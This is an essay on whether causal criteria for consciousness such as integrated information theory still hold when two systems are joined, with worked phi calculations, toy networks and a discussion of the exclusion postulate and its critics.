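# Joining conscious systems: why causal criteria for consciousness may not compose, and what this means for substrate independence

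## Causal criteria for consciousness and the four questions that joining raises

On many theories of consciousness, a system is conscious because its parts, usually neurons or brain areas, affect one another in the right way. Theorists disagree about which way is right, and they mostly consider one system at a time. They have given less attention to what happens when someone connects two systems that each have the right causal structure. The connected pair is itself a system, which may or may not have that structure, and connecting the two may change whether each still counts as conscious. If several of these systems are conscious at once, it is unclear how many minds are present and how their experiences relate. The answers bear on an older debate about whether consciousness depends on what a system is made of or only on how its parts affect one another.

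### Consciousness, subjects and criteria

In this literature, consciousness means experience. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) uses the standard philosophical phrase, by which being conscious means there is "something it is like to be" you. There is something it is like to hear the ocean or to dream of a friend's face, and presumably nothing it is like to be a brick. Consciousness in this sense doesn't require intelligence or speech, and Albantakis and colleagues think an experience could even lack any sense of self.

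A subject is whoever or whatever has an experience. Ordinarily one living person is one subject, but the definition allows a subject to be smaller than a person, such as one hemisphere of a brain, or larger, such as a group of people.

Experiences have unity when one subject has them together, from one point of view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* gives the example of a person who sees a cue ball and experiences its white colour and round shape inseparably. If one person saw only the colour and another only the shape, both experiences would occur, but nobody would have them together.

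A criterion for consciousness is a condition that theorists propose as sufficient, or as both necessary and sufficient, for a system to be conscious. If a joined system fails a criterion that is only sufficient, it might still be conscious for some other reason, but if the criterion is also necessary, the system is not conscious. Albantakis and colleagues claim that their theory's criterion is both necessary and sufficient.

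The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed that theory, integrated information theory (IIT), in 2004. Integrated information measures how much a system's causal power depends on its parts acting together. According to IIT, a system is conscious when it has more integrated information than every other system that shares parts with it. The light sensors in a digital camera respond to the scene but have no effect on one another, so together they have zero integrated information, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, even though a person looking at the photograph sees a single picture.

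Other theorists look for different causal patterns. According to global workspace theory, a system is conscious of some information when it broadcasts that information to many specialised processes, such as those for speech, memory and planning. According to recurrent processing theory, perception becomes conscious when later stages of processing feed signals back to earlier ones. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on functional organisation, the pattern of causal relations among a system's inputs, inner states and outputs. Some supporters of the workspace and recurrent theories mean them only as accounts of how brains work, so applying them to joined systems in general requires extending them first.

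### Causal graphs

All of these criteria concern a system's causal graph, which consists of its units and the influences between them. Setting some units and observing what others do reveals these influences. People usually draw the units as points and the influences as arrows.

Imagine three lamps, A, B and C. Lamp A goes on and off at random, and one second later B and C each copy it. Someone who only watches the lamps will see that B and C always match, and might suppose that B controls C. To find out, she has to intervene. She disconnects B from A's signal and holds B on, and C still copies A. When she reconnects B and holds A on, both B and C come on a second later. So the causal graph has arrows from A to B and from A to C, but none between B and C.

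The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines an intervention as setting a variable by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves the rest of the system alone. On the graph, this means "breaking the arrows" that point into that variable. Observation cannot replace intervention, because two things can regularly occur together without one causing the other. Pearl (2009), in *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, mentions the barometer, whose reading is correlated with rain even though moving the needle does not make it rain.

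The lamps need a loop to resemble the systems that interest consciousness researchers. Suppose that A stops switching at random and starts copying C, so that A and C affect each other. The graphs in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mostly have no loops, but brains have many, and IIT requires them. Theorists handle loops by working in time steps, so that the state of each unit depends on the states of the units one step earlier. Three lamps have eight possible combinations of on and off. To describe such a system completely, Albantakis and colleagues suppose that someone sets it to each combination in turn, and they record how likely each combination is to come next. The resulting table is the starting point for everything else in IIT, and physical properties of the units that the table doesn't capture play no role.

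A claim that two systems have the same causal graph has to cover the rule each unit follows as well as the arrows between units. If C did the opposite of A instead of copying it, the arrows would be the same but the lamps would behave differently. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, includes such rules in his definition of functional organisation. The definition specifies the number of components, the possible states of each, how each component's state depends on earlier states and on inputs, and how outputs depend on the components. It leaves everything else about the components open.

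The graph also depends on its grain, which is the size of the units and the length of the time steps used to draw it. Chalmers points out that at a coarse grain, a brain could count as a system of just two components, its hemispheres. He thinks the grain of neurons is usually more informative.

### Joining two systems

Joining two systems means adding causal links between them without changing the links inside each. A surgeon who ran a bundle of nerve fibres from one brain to another would be joining them, but if she also removed tissue from each brain, she would be doing more than joining. The joined brains may start to behave differently because each now receives signals from the other, even though their internal wiring is unchanged.

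Suppose that both systems met some criterion for consciousness before anyone joined them. Four questions then come up:

1. Does the whole meet the criterion?
2. Do the two parts still meet it?
3. If the whole and the parts all meet it, how many subjects are there?
4. Do the experiences of the parts fix the experience of the whole?

Joining takes nothing away from either system, but this does not guarantee that the answer to questions 1 and 2 is yes. Properties often fail to carry over from parts to wholes. Two narrow bookcases may each stand firmly, but if someone bolts one on top of the other, the result may topple at a push, although both bookcases are as sound as before. A thing can also lose a property when it becomes part of something larger. If someone removes the wall between two rooms, the tallest person in one of them may no longer be the tallest person in the room, even though their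 height has not changed.

Height is an intrinsic property, meaning that a person has it regardless of what exists outside them, whereas being the tallest depends on who else is around. On IIT, consciousness is more like being the tallest, though many people would expect it to be like height. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, explain that a patch of matter is conscious only if its integrated information is greater than that of every patch overlapping it, so whether it is conscious depends partly on matter outside it. Confusingly, IIT's supporters also call experience "intrinsic". Barrett and colleagues suggest reading the word more weakly, to mean only that consciousness does not depend on any outside observer's point of view.

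*When do parts form wholes?* (McQueen and Tsuchiya, 2023) describes four units in two pairs. A and B swap states at every time step, and so do C and D. With no links between the pairs, the four units together contain no information about their past and future beyond what the pairs already contain, so the whole has no integration. Adding links between A and C and between B and D may give the whole some integration, but under IIT it is conscious only if it also scores higher than both pairs. If it does, the pairs are no longer conscious, even though every link inside them is still there. If it scores lower than they do, the pairs remain conscious and the whole is not. A larger system containing all four units, or one that shares only C and D with them, could in turn score higher than the whole, which would then not be conscious.

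McQueen and Tsuchiya ask when parts make up an object, and they stay neutral about consciousness. The conclusions about consciousness follow from the usual reading of IIT.

A larger system does not always have more integrated information than a smaller one within it. Albantakis and colleagues give a simulated network of three units in which integrated information (φs) is 0.17 for one pair, 0.13 for all three units and 0.06 for one member of the pair alone. IIT measures φs across a system's minimum partition, the cut that makes the least difference to the system. If IIT is right, the pair is therefore the conscious system, and the remaining unit is not part of it.

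The answers are guesses for anything larger than such toy networks. McQueen and Tsuchiya consider a classroom where the students keep responding to one another, and conclude that the students are conscious but the class is not, because each brain has far more feedback within it than with other brains. This is plausible, but it rests on a rough comparison of feedback. Barrett and colleagues stress that nobody has yet computed IIT's measures for any real physical system.

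Question 3 comes up only for criteria that let a whole and its parts qualify at the same time. Two conscious systems overlap when they share parts, and they are nested when one lies wholly inside the other. For example, two atoms that share a pair of electrons overlap without either being inside the other, while an oxygen atom is nested in a water molecule. If two joined systems and the whole they form all meet a criterion, three systems qualify, and two of them are nested in the third.

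A joined system and its two parts may all be conscious without being three subjects. A woman and all of her except one finger are two different collections of matter, and both include a working brain, but no one would conclude that two people are thinking. Similarly, the whole and its parts might be several ways of drawing a boundary around one stream of experience. Or there might be three streams, each with its own point of view. A criterion can determine which systems are conscious without determining how many streams there are. IIT avoids this problem with its exclusion rule, on which at most one of several overlapping systems is conscious.

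Question 4 is whether the parts' experiences determine what the whole's experience is like. They don't if two joined systems could have parts with exactly the same experiences but wholes with different ones. In that case, something else, perhaps the arrangement of the new links, must contribute. Two suitcases strapped together illustrate both possibilities: the weight of the bundle follows from the weight of each suitcase, but whether it fits through a narrow door depends on how they are strapped. In the cue ball example, if one part sees white and the other sees a round shape, it is not obvious that anything sees a round white ball. Philosophers call the general puzzle of how several subjects' experiences could make up one subject's experience the combination problem.

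### What joining has to do with material

Causal-graph invariance is the claim that two systems with the same causal graph have the same experience. Substrate independence is the claim that consciousness does not depend on what a system is made of. People often take it to imply that something other than living tissue could be conscious.

Chalmers defends a version of causal-graph invariance, which he calls the principle of organizational invariance. Under this principle, two systems have the same experience if their causal organisation matches at a grain fine enough to determine how they are disposed to behave, and if they are in corresponding states at the time. Without the second condition, a sleeping person would count as having the same experience as his waking twin. Mogensen (2024), in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that the principle is weaker than one might expect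 substrate independence to be. It could be true even if the laws of nature allowed only neurons and similar cells to have the organisation that consciousness requires. It also covers only what can happen under the actual laws of nature, so material could still make a difference in worlds with other laws.

Joining makes it less clear what "the same causal graph" means. If two copies of a system have the same internal causal links and one is joined to something larger, then on IIT the joined copy might stop being conscious while the other remains conscious. The two copies have the same internal graph and are made of the same material, so a defender of causal-graph invariance would have to say how far beyond the system's boundary the graph extends.

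## How integration is measured, and why joining changes the result

Researchers measure integration by cutting a system into parts, usually in a simulation, and working out how much causal power is lost. When two systems are joined, the connection between them becomes another place to cut. IIT scores a system by the cut that makes the least difference, so a weak connection can give the joined system a low score even if each system scored high on its own.

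### A toy example

Counting links is enough to show the effect. The toy that follows is only an illustration, and IIT's own measure is more complicated.

Suppose there are two groups of four units. Every unit has a two-way link to each of the other three units in its group, and no links run between the groups. In this example, the score of a set of units is the smallest number of links that must be cut to divide the set in two. Detaching one unit from its group takes three cuts, and splitting the group into two pairs takes four, so each group scores 3. The two groups together score 0, because they are already separate.

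Four links, added one at a time, now join the two groups. Each link connects a unit in one group to a unit in the other, and no unit gets more than one new link.

| Links between the groups | Score of each group | Score of the whole | Sets scoring 3 or more | Highest scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | the two groups |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | the two groups |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | the two groups |
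| 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | a tie between overlapping sets |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 15 | the whole |

Suppose that, under some theory, a score of 3 is sufficient for consciousness. With one or two links between the groups, both groups meet the criterion and the whole does not. With four links, 15 sets meet it: the two groups, the whole, the eight sets that leave out one unit, and the four sets that leave out one unit and its partner in the other group. All 15 are drawn from the same eight units, so the theory would still need a way to determine how many subjects there are.

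Suppose instead that a set is conscious if and only if it scores higher than every set overlapping it. With one or two links between the groups, each group is conscious. With four links, the whole scores higher than either group, so the whole is conscious and the groups no longer are, although each group still scores 3 and the links inside it are unchanged.

With three links, the whole ties with both groups and with three sets that leave out one or both of the units that have no link to the other group. None of these six scores higher than every set it overlaps, and every other set overlaps one that scores higher, so nothing in the system is conscious. A fourth link would restore consciousness, but in one system instead of the original two.

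### The steps of IIT's measure

The toy example leaves out how strong each influence is, how reliably the units respond and what state they are in, all of which IIT takes into account. *System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2023) defines φs as it is used in IIT 4.0 and applies it to small simulated networks. One of these networks consists of two joined pairs, so it can illustrate each step.

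The network has four units, A, B, C and D, each either ON (+1) or OFF (−1). A and B form one pair, and C and D form the other. A unit's next state depends on x, a weighted sum of the current states, with weights of 0.4 for its partner, 0.3 for itself and 0.15 for each unit in the other pair. The unit will be ON at the next step with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−3x)), so ON and OFF are equally likely when x is 0, and OFF is very likely when x is −1. All four units are currently OFF.

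To test whether the pair AB is conscious under IIT, we first hold everything outside the pair in its current state, so C and D stay OFF throughout. When A and B are also both OFF, each has a total of −1 and stays OFF with probability 0.953.

Next, IIT finds the pair's selected effect, which is the next state that its present state does most to bring about. IIT multiplies the probability of each possible next state by the base-2 logarithm of how many times more probable that state is than if the pair had started in a random state. The product is largest for the state where both units stay OFF, which has a probability of 0.953 × 0.953 = 0.907. The selected cause is the past state that best accounts for the present one, found by a similar calculation run backwards. It is again both units OFF, with a probability of 0.465.

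Because intrinsic information is a product, adding units can lower it. A single unit whose next state is certain has an intrinsic information of 1. If a second unit that behaves like a fair coin is added, no joint state has more than a 50% chance of occurring, and intrinsic information falls to 0.5. Marshall and colleagues show a similar effect with four fully predictable units, whose intrinsic information is 4. When they make one unit noisy, so that it enters its expected state only 60% of the time, intrinsic information drops to 1.95.

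The next step is to cut a connection, which means replacing the signal along it with a fair coin toss. If the connection from B to A is cut, A's chance of staying OFF is 0.953 when the coin stands for B being OFF and 0.646 when it stands for B being ON, which averages to about 0.799. If B's input from A is also random, the chance that both stay OFF falls from 0.907 to 0.639.

For a system in state s, with selected effect e and selected cause c, the losses from a cut are:

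φe = p(e | s) × log₂ [ p(e | s) / p_cut(e | s) ]

φc = p(c | s) × log₂ [ p(s | c) / p_cut(s | c) ]

Here p(e | s) is the probability of e given s, and p_cut is the same probability after the cut. In the published version of IIT 4.0, Albantakis and colleagues count negative values as zero. For the pair AB, φe is 0.907 × log₂(0.907 / 0.639), or 0.46, and φc is 0.465 times the same logarithm, or 0.235. The integrated information across the cut is the smaller of the two:

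φs (for a given cut) = min(φc, φe)

IIT takes the smaller of the two losses because a conscious system must both affect itself and be affected by itself. Albantakis and colleagues derive this rule from the principle of minimal existence, that "nothing exists more than the least it exists". The principle is a philosophical assumption, and someone who averaged the two losses instead would get different scores.

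A cut can also block signals in one direction only, for a reason Marshall and colleagues explain in an appendix to the 2022 preprint. If a part receives signals from the rest of a system but sends none back, cutting the links in both directions would make a difference, even though the part contributes nothing to what the rest of the system does. Cutting only the part's outputs makes no difference, so φs is zero. If a surgeon joined two brains by a bundle of nerve fibres that carried signals one way only, the joined whole would have a φs of zero however thick the bundle was.

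### Finding the weakest cut

A large system can be cut in an enormous number of ways, and comparing the raw losses would be misleading. Suppose each unit in the toy had two links to the other group. Detaching one unit would then cut 5 links and separating the groups would cut 8, so detaching the unit would lose less by raw count. But detaching the unit would cut 5 of its 7 possible links, while separating the groups would cut 8 of the 16 possible links between them. Relative to what is possible, the connection between the groups is weaker.

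IIT makes the same kind of correction. It divides the φs of each cut by the most that such a cut could make of a difference, and the minimum partition is the cut with the smallest ratio:

minimum partition = the cut with the smallest φs / N

N is the number of one-way connections that the cut severs, including any that could exist but don't. Marshall and colleagues prove that N is the largest value φs can take for that cut. Roughly, replacing one input with a coin toss can at most halve the probability that the receiving unit goes into its selected state, and each halving loses one unit of information. Dividing by N is only used to choose the cut. The system's φs is the loss across that cut before the division.

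This kind of normalisation predates IIT 4.0. Balduzzi and Tononi (2008), in *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, use one to find a system's "weakest link", because some cuts through a system of two independent couples miss the obvious division between the couples. Albantakis and colleagues mention a case similar to two joined brains, in which a few interconnected units form a "bridge" between two large sets. The minimum partition separates the two sets when the calculation is normalised, but would otherwise tend to pick out a single unit.

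For the pair AB, cutting one direction gives half the φs of cutting both. N is also half as large, so the ratio of φs to N is the same for both cuts. In a tie, IIT uses the cut with the larger φs, which here is the cut in both directions, so the pair has a φs of 0.235.

The last step compares φs across all overlapping sets of units. The set with the highest value is a complex, meaning a conscious system, and every set that overlaps it is excluded. The search then starts again among the remaining units. If two overlapping sets tie for the highest value, Marshall and colleagues exclude both and continue with the rest, because they consider neither definite.

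### What happens to the joined pairs

Marshall and colleagues report a φs of 0.1477 for the four units together, and the minimum partition separates AB from CD. Each pair scores 0.235, so the two pairs are conscious and the whole is not. The paper doesn't report the score for a pair, but it can be calculated from the published weights and formulas, which also give 0.1477 for the whole.

Removing the links between the pairs, with every other weight unchanged, gives each pair a φs of about 0.54. So joining the pairs more than halves each one's score, even though the links inside them stay the same. This couldn't happen in the toy, where a group's score depends only on its own links.

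The drop comes from pinning C and D OFF, which makes their signals push A and B towards OFF. A would then probably stay OFF whatever B did, so cutting B's signal changes little. If C and D were ON while A and B were OFF, their signals would push A and B towards ON, and A's next state would depend heavily on B's present one. The φs of AB would then be about 0.73, higher than before joining. A system's φs thus depends on its neighbours even before IIT compares it with any rival.

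### Fault lines

Marshall and colleagues call such a weak point a fault line. They compare the joined pairs with two other networks of four units that follow the same rule and are in the same state. In one, strong links run around a ring in one direction and slightly weaker links run in the other, with no obvious place to cut. Its φs is 0.3393, which is 48.1% of its intrinsic information (its causal power before anyone considers cuts). In the other network, three units have strong links to one another and the fourth has only weak links to them. Its φs is 0.0628, or 10.0% of its intrinsic information. The joined pairs fall between the two, at 21.2%.

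Weakly attaching a single unit lowers the score more than weakly connecting two pairs. This suggests that a small, loosely connected addition can reduce a whole's score more than a large one. A person with one extra, weakly connected neuron might be a poorer candidate for consciousness than the same person without it, and IIT would then exclude the neuron.

Adding units doesn't always lower φs, though. Marshall and colleagues describe a network of eight units, five of which, A to E, form a symmetrical ring. They start from A and add the others one at a time. φs stays low for sets of one to four because detaching the last unit never cuts any of the strongest links. It rises sharply when the fifth unit closes the ring. Adding F, G or H then creates a new fault line and lowers φs again. The eight units end up as three conscious systems: F alone with a φs of 0.49, the ring with 0.12, and the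 pair GH with 0.06.

The single unit F scores four times as high as the ring because it has a very strong link to itself. Many people would count this against the measure. But F's score doesn't disqualify the ring, because a system only has to score higher than systems that share units with it, and F and the ring share none.

Those rivals can lie both inside and outside the winner. In the three-unit network that Albantakis and colleagues use to introduce IIT 4.0, the winner is a pair of units with rivals of both kinds. Adding the second unit to the first raises the score, and adding the third lowers it.

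Noise can also change which systems are conscious without changing any arrows in the graph. In *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*, Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2026) vary how predictably the units behave in a network of six. When the units are fairly predictable, all six form one complex. Past a certain level of randomness, the network splits into complexes of two units each. A drug that made neurons less reliable might likewise separate two joined brains without cutting a fibre, though nobody has calculated this for anything like a brain.

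### Which criteria survive joining

Criteria for consciousness differ in how they react to joining, and this depends on their logical form more than on what they measure.

Some criteria for consciousness still hold no matter what is added to the system. Suppose a theory says that a system is conscious if it contains a feedback loop, as in a crude version of recurrent processing theory. If two systems each contain a loop, they still do after someone joins them, and so does the whole. But almost any larger system also meets this criterion. A brain together with the chair under it would count as conscious, because it contains every loop that the brain contains. Someone who wants to avoid this result has to add a condition, and the natural one is that the parts of the system must work together.

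A condition like that usually requires every cut to pass some test. For example, the toy criterion on which a score of 3 suffices requires every cut to sever at least three links. Similarly, the condition that every unit can influence every other by some route requires signals to cross every cut in both directions. Two parts can each meet such a criterion while the whole they form fails it, because joining them introduces a cut between the parts, and that cut fails the test if the connection is too weak.

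The parts will still meet such a criterion after joining if the score depends only on links inside a system, but they may not if outside units affect it. Under a hypothetical theory on which any system with a φs of at least 0.4 is conscious, the two pairs in the example would both be conscious before joining, at 0.54 each. Afterwards each pair would have 0.235 and the whole would have 0.1477, so nothing would be conscious. IIT has no such threshold, but the example shows that joining could remove consciousness from two systems without giving it to a third, even under a theory that involves no comparison between systems.

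Under IIT's criterion, and in the version of the toy where only the highest score counts, whether a system is conscious depends on how its score compares with the scores of overlapping systems. The whole and its parts can therefore never all be conscious, and a tie can leave none of them conscious. The comparison also makes changes abrupt, since each new link in the toy raises the whole's score by only one, but both groups stop being conscious at the third link. IIT's supporters defend this comparison by arguing that experience has definite borders.

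### Is φ uniquely defined?

The comparison between systems can depend on small differences in φs, so it matters whether there is one correct way to calculate φs. Critics have raised several doubts about whether there is.

The definition of integrated information keeps changing. A simple test case is McQueen and Tsuchiya's pair of units that swap states at every step. They report that the pair has integrated information of 2 under integrated information theory (IIT) 2.0 and 1 under IIT 3.0. The IIT 4.0 formula gives 2 again, because the swap is certain and cutting both links reduces its probability to a quarter. The pair has none under the definition that Mayner and colleagues published in April 2026. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (Kearney, 2026) lists inconsistencies between the measures among the standing criticisms of IIT.

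Mayner and colleagues changed the definition because they think a system must provide itself with alternatives. If a unit is certain to keep its present state, then from its own standpoint no other state is possible, so it makes no difference to itself. They therefore cap a system's φs at −log₂ p, where p is the probability of its selected cause or effect, whichever is more probable. If the effect is certain, the cap is zero. A completely random system also scores zero, because it favours no state. A single unit that tends to keep its present state scores highest, at 0.427, when it does so about 74% of the time. Mayner and colleagues add that a system with almost no randomness in its smallest units may still have alternatives at a coarser grain.

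The change reverses the result for the joined pairs. Each pair stays OFF with probability 0.907, so its φs is now at most −log₂ 0.907, or 0.140. The cap for all four units together is 0.28, so their score of 0.1477 is unchanged and is now the highest. No other set of units has a score close to these. The margin is small and the network is artificial, but the same network contains two conscious subjects, the pairs, under the 2023 definition and only one, the whole, under the 2026 definition.

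IIT's supporters deny that their measure is arbitrary. Albantakis and colleagues argue that consciousness is the way it is, so the quantity that corresponds to it must be unique too. They cite a proof that only one way of measuring the difference between two probability distributions has three properties that IIT requires, which they call causality, specificity and intrinsicality. Earlier versions of IIT lacked this constraint. But the proof establishes only how to measure a difference, not which distributions to compare or how to combine the results. Mayner and colleagues keep the same measure of difference but apply it to one more comparison, and this change alone reverses the result above.

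A second doubt is that even a fixed definition may give more than one answer. IIT 3.0 describes an experience by sets of probabilities for a system's past and future states, given the current states of its parts. It selects the sets that are hardest to reduce to separate pieces. In *Computing Integrated Information*, Krohn and Ostwald (2016) recalculated a standard IIT 3.0 example and found that several sets could tie. When they do, the theory doesn't determine which experience the system has. The overall amount of integrated information also depends on these sets, so a tie can affect it too.

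IIT 4.0 deals with part of this. It uses φs to decide which system is conscious and works out the character of the experience afterwards, so a tie in the second calculation no longer affects the first. If two causes or two effects tie within the φs calculation, IIT 4.0 uses the one that gives the higher φs. Marshall and colleagues discuss a network with two tied causes that give the same φs, so the tie makes no difference to which system is conscious.

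Ties between overlapping systems are harder to dismiss. Excluding both systems gives a definite answer, but it can be strange. As the toy example with three links shows, two systems could lose consciousness because a third, which contains them, had reached exactly the same level of integration. Exact ties are probably rare in brains, where no two connections are quite alike. But they are easy to produce in symmetrical networks, and a theory meant to cover every physical system has to cover those too.

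The third doubt is whether φ has a value for most physical things. McQueen and Tsuchiya discuss an objection by Barrett and Mediano that IIT 3.0 is defined only for networks of separate units that change state in discrete steps, according to fixed probabilities. If physics ultimately describes the world as continuous fields, there may be no such units. McQueen and Tsuchiya reply that IIT is unfinished and that its concepts can be kept even if its formalism changes. They note that researchers have already extended IIT 3.0 to quantum networks. They don't claim to have solved the problem of continuous systems, and their own examples assume a division into units, such as treating a lake as many interacting portions of water.

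## The rule that only one of several overlapping systems is conscious

Even if IIT's supporters agreed on how to calculate φs, they would still have to explain why only the system with the highest φs is conscious when several overlap. If any φs above zero were enough for consciousness, two joined brains and the whole they form could all be conscious at once.

### Where the rule comes from

IIT's supporters start from axioms, which are features they think every conceivable experience has. From each axiom they infer a postulate, a property that any conscious system must have. The exclusion rule is one of these postulates. Blackmon (2021), in *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems*, quotes it from the 2014 paper that introduced IIT 3.0: "Of all overlapping sets of elements, only one set can be conscious". The conscious set is the one with the most integrated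 information.

*Why Consciousness Can't Overlap* (Mørch, 2025) explains that the axiom behind the rule made two claims in IIT 3.0. The first was that only one experience exists at a time, with its full content, instead of several partial ones. The second was that each experience has definite borders, so it includes some things and leaves others out. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, give the example of someone who dreams of lying in bed while a real alarm bell rings unheard. They claim that the dreamer does not also have a second experience of the same scene without its colours, or one that includes the bell.

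They apply the same idea to time. If each moment of a person's experience lasts about a tenth of a second, there is no second experience alongside it whose moments last a microsecond or an hour. Under the rule, a system is conscious only at the grain (the size of its units and the length of its time steps) that gives it the most integrated information.

IIT 4.0 keeps only the claim about definiteness. Albantakis and colleagues describe someone who wakes up and sees a white wall, a bed and her own body. Her experience includes the whole scene in front of her, not just the left half, and it doesn't include the wall behind her head. They infer that a conscious system must have its causal power as one particular set of units. This inference alone doesn't rule out overlapping conscious systems. They rule out overlap by identifying that set as the one with the highest score.

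Tononi's papers from 2004 to 2009 appear to contain only half of the rule. In that version, a set of units inside a more integrated set didn't count as conscious, but a larger, less integrated system containing a conscious one could. A brain and the society around it might therefore both have been conscious.

### Whether definite borders rule out overlap

Chalmers pointed out in 2015 that a system can have definite borders and still overlap other systems, and Mørch develops the objection. A county has a definite border even though it lies inside a country that has one too. A brain and one of its hemispheres could likewise each have an experience with definite borders. The axiom requires that there be a fact about what each experience includes, which still allows a second experience inside the first.

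Mørch is willing to grant the axiom itself, even though some experiences seem to count against it. For example, someone who glances at a speckled hen sees many speckles but no particular number of them. Mørch suggests that this experience still has definite content, namely a hen with an indefinite number of speckles.

The older wording of the axiom includes the claim that only one experience is going on, which seems to avoid the objection. But the evidence for that claim is introspection, which Blackmon argues can't support it. A woman who looks inward and finds nobody else there learns only that she isn't having anyone else's experience. If a smaller subject shared part of her brain, it could also look inward and conclude that it was alone.

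Tononi and Koch have also appealed to parsimony, the principle that we shouldn't posit more things than we need. One conscious system is simpler than many overlapping ones. Mørch replies that anyone who accepts a whole has already accepted its parts, so the parts don't count as extra things. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel makes a similar point by asking whether a hydrogen atom is an unnecessary entity once we accept its proton and electron. Blackmon adds that the rule reduces the number of conscious things only by increasing the number of kinds of thing, because under it two systems with identical insides can differ in whether they are conscious.

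Tononi and Koch have a better argument, based on causes. They argue that if a neuron makes a certain difference within one conscious system, it can't make the same difference again within an overlapping one, because we would be counting that difference twice. But counting something twice is a mistake only if we add up the results. A bag of flour adds to the weight of the shelf it sits on and to the weight of the cupboard that contains the shelf, and both weights are real. Blackmon notes that overlapping things all have mass, temperature, energy and charge, and physicists don't try to pick one of them as the only thing that has these properties.

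The best answer for IIT's supporters is probably the principle of maximal existence. In their view, to exist physically is to have causal power, and φs measures how far something exists as one thing. Where several candidates overlap, only the one that exists the most counts as existing. This closes the gap, since the other candidates are no longer conscious systems with borders of their own. But the principle is an extra premise that nobody finds by examining their own experience. It also isn't obvious why existing less than another candidate should mean not existing at all.

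### When parts form a whole

Taken literally, the principle of maximal existence is about which things exist, whether or not they are conscious. McQueen and Tsuchiya propose using the exclusion rule to settle a long-running dispute in metaphysics about when several things make up a further thing. Nihilists say they never do, so there are particles but no molecules. Universalists say they always do, so there is an object made up of a coffee mug and the King of England. Most people would prefer something in between, but it is hard to say what. Peter van Inwagen proposed that things make up a whole only when they make up something alive. Trenton Merricks proposed that the whole must be conscious, because he thinks only conscious beings have causal powers beyond those of their parts.

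Intermediate answers tend to be vague. There are borderline cases of being alive, but it is hard to understand a borderline case of existing. McQueen and Tsuchiya think integrated information does better because it gives exact answers for the systems it applies to. They propose that a set of units makes up a whole if it is a complex, or if it has some integrated information of its own as part of a complex. Without the second condition, a conscious brain region would have no neurons or molecules as parts, only whatever the smallest units are.

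McQueen and Tsuchiya test the proposal on several cases, using the amount of feedback as a rough guide. A starling in a flock adjusts its flight to about seven neighbours, whereas a typical neuron in a mammal's brain exchanges signals with thousands of others. So the starlings probably exist and the flock doesn't. A lake exists if it scores higher than its water molecules; otherwise, only the molecules exist. Tables probably don't exist, a result they accept.

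The internet is the case closest to joining. If it ever became more integrated than a human brain, they expect our brains would still exist as parts of it. But on the usual reading of IIT, we would no longer be conscious.

This is a problem for the defence of the exclusion rule. If a brain can exist inside the internet, or a neuron inside a brain, then overlapping things can both exist. A supporter of the rule would have to add that parts exist only as components of the system the rule selects, and that being conscious requires existing in one's own right. These claims may be true, but they are close to what the rule was meant to establish.

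### Connecting two people more and more strongly

Tononi and Koch consider two people having a conversation. Each affects the other, so the pair has some integrated information, but much less than either brain. Under the exclusion rule, each person has an experience and the pair has none of its own. They illustrate this with a simulated system in which five small complexes each have integrated information of 0.19, while the larger system containing them has 0.03.

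They also consider the corpus callosum, the bundle of about 200 million fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres. They predict that if someone gradually weakened these fibres, at some point a minimal further change would split one mind into two, because the score of the whole brain would fall below the scores of the hemispheres.

The same reasoning works in reverse for two people. If surgeons connected two brains with artificial fibres and slowly strengthened the signals, there would at first be two subjects who influence each other, much as they would in conversation. If the combined system's score then passed the score of each brain, there would suddenly be one subject, and neither of the original two would be conscious any more.

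The joined pairs from the previous section show how small the decisive change can be. Marshall and colleagues gave each link between the pairs a weight of 0.15. Applying their 2023 formulas with other weights, and leaving everything else the same, gives these results:

| Weight of each link between the pairs | φs of each pair | φs of the whole | What is conscious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.535 | 0 | the two pairs |
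| 0.10 | 0.315 | 0.110 | the two pairs |
| 0.15 | 0.235 | 0.148 | the two pairs |
| 0.19 | 0.185 | 0.174 | the two pairs |
| 0.20 | 0.174 | 0.180 | the whole |
| 0.25 | 0.127 | 0.077 | the two pairs |

Raising the weight from 0.19 to 0.20 hardly changes the scores, but two subjects become one. Stronger links don't always raise the whole's score, as the last row shows. At a weight of 0.25, the units hold one another OFF so firmly that no single unit makes much difference. The weakest cut is then the one that blocks a single unit's outputs, and the whole's score drops.

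Such a switch would be difficult to detect in people. A tiny change in the fibres would only slightly change what the two brains do, so both mouths would presumably go on saying that nothing had happened. But according to IIT, neither brain would be a subject any longer, and there would be a single subject with two mouths.

Schwitzgebel objects that on this view, a small change in a larger system could end the consciousness of its parts. His example is an election with so many questions on the ballot that the electorate becomes highly integrated. Since one system's score either exceeds another's or doesn't, there would be an exact point at which one more vote made all the voters unconscious. The objection doesn't depend on elections, but the example is weak because votes flow from the voters to the count and little flows back, and a system with only one-way causal influence has a φs of zero.

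Mørch (2019), in *Is Consciousness Intrinsic?*, gives a better example. A grid is a network in which every unit has the same kind of links to a few neighbours, and under IIT a suitable grid gains integrated information as it grows. Suppose ten brains are connected in such a grid. At first the grid has far less integrated information than each brain, but people keep adding brains until, perhaps with the trillionth, it has more. At that moment every brain in the grid stops being conscious, including brains so far from the new one that it has had no effect on them. Tononi replied that any noise in the connections would at some point stop the grid's integrated information from rising, which may well prevent this from happening to real brains. Mørch answers that a grid without noise still seems possible in principle, and that a grid of simpler conscious units might exceed them even in practice,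 because each unit has less integrated information.

### One conscious system and its unconscious duplicate

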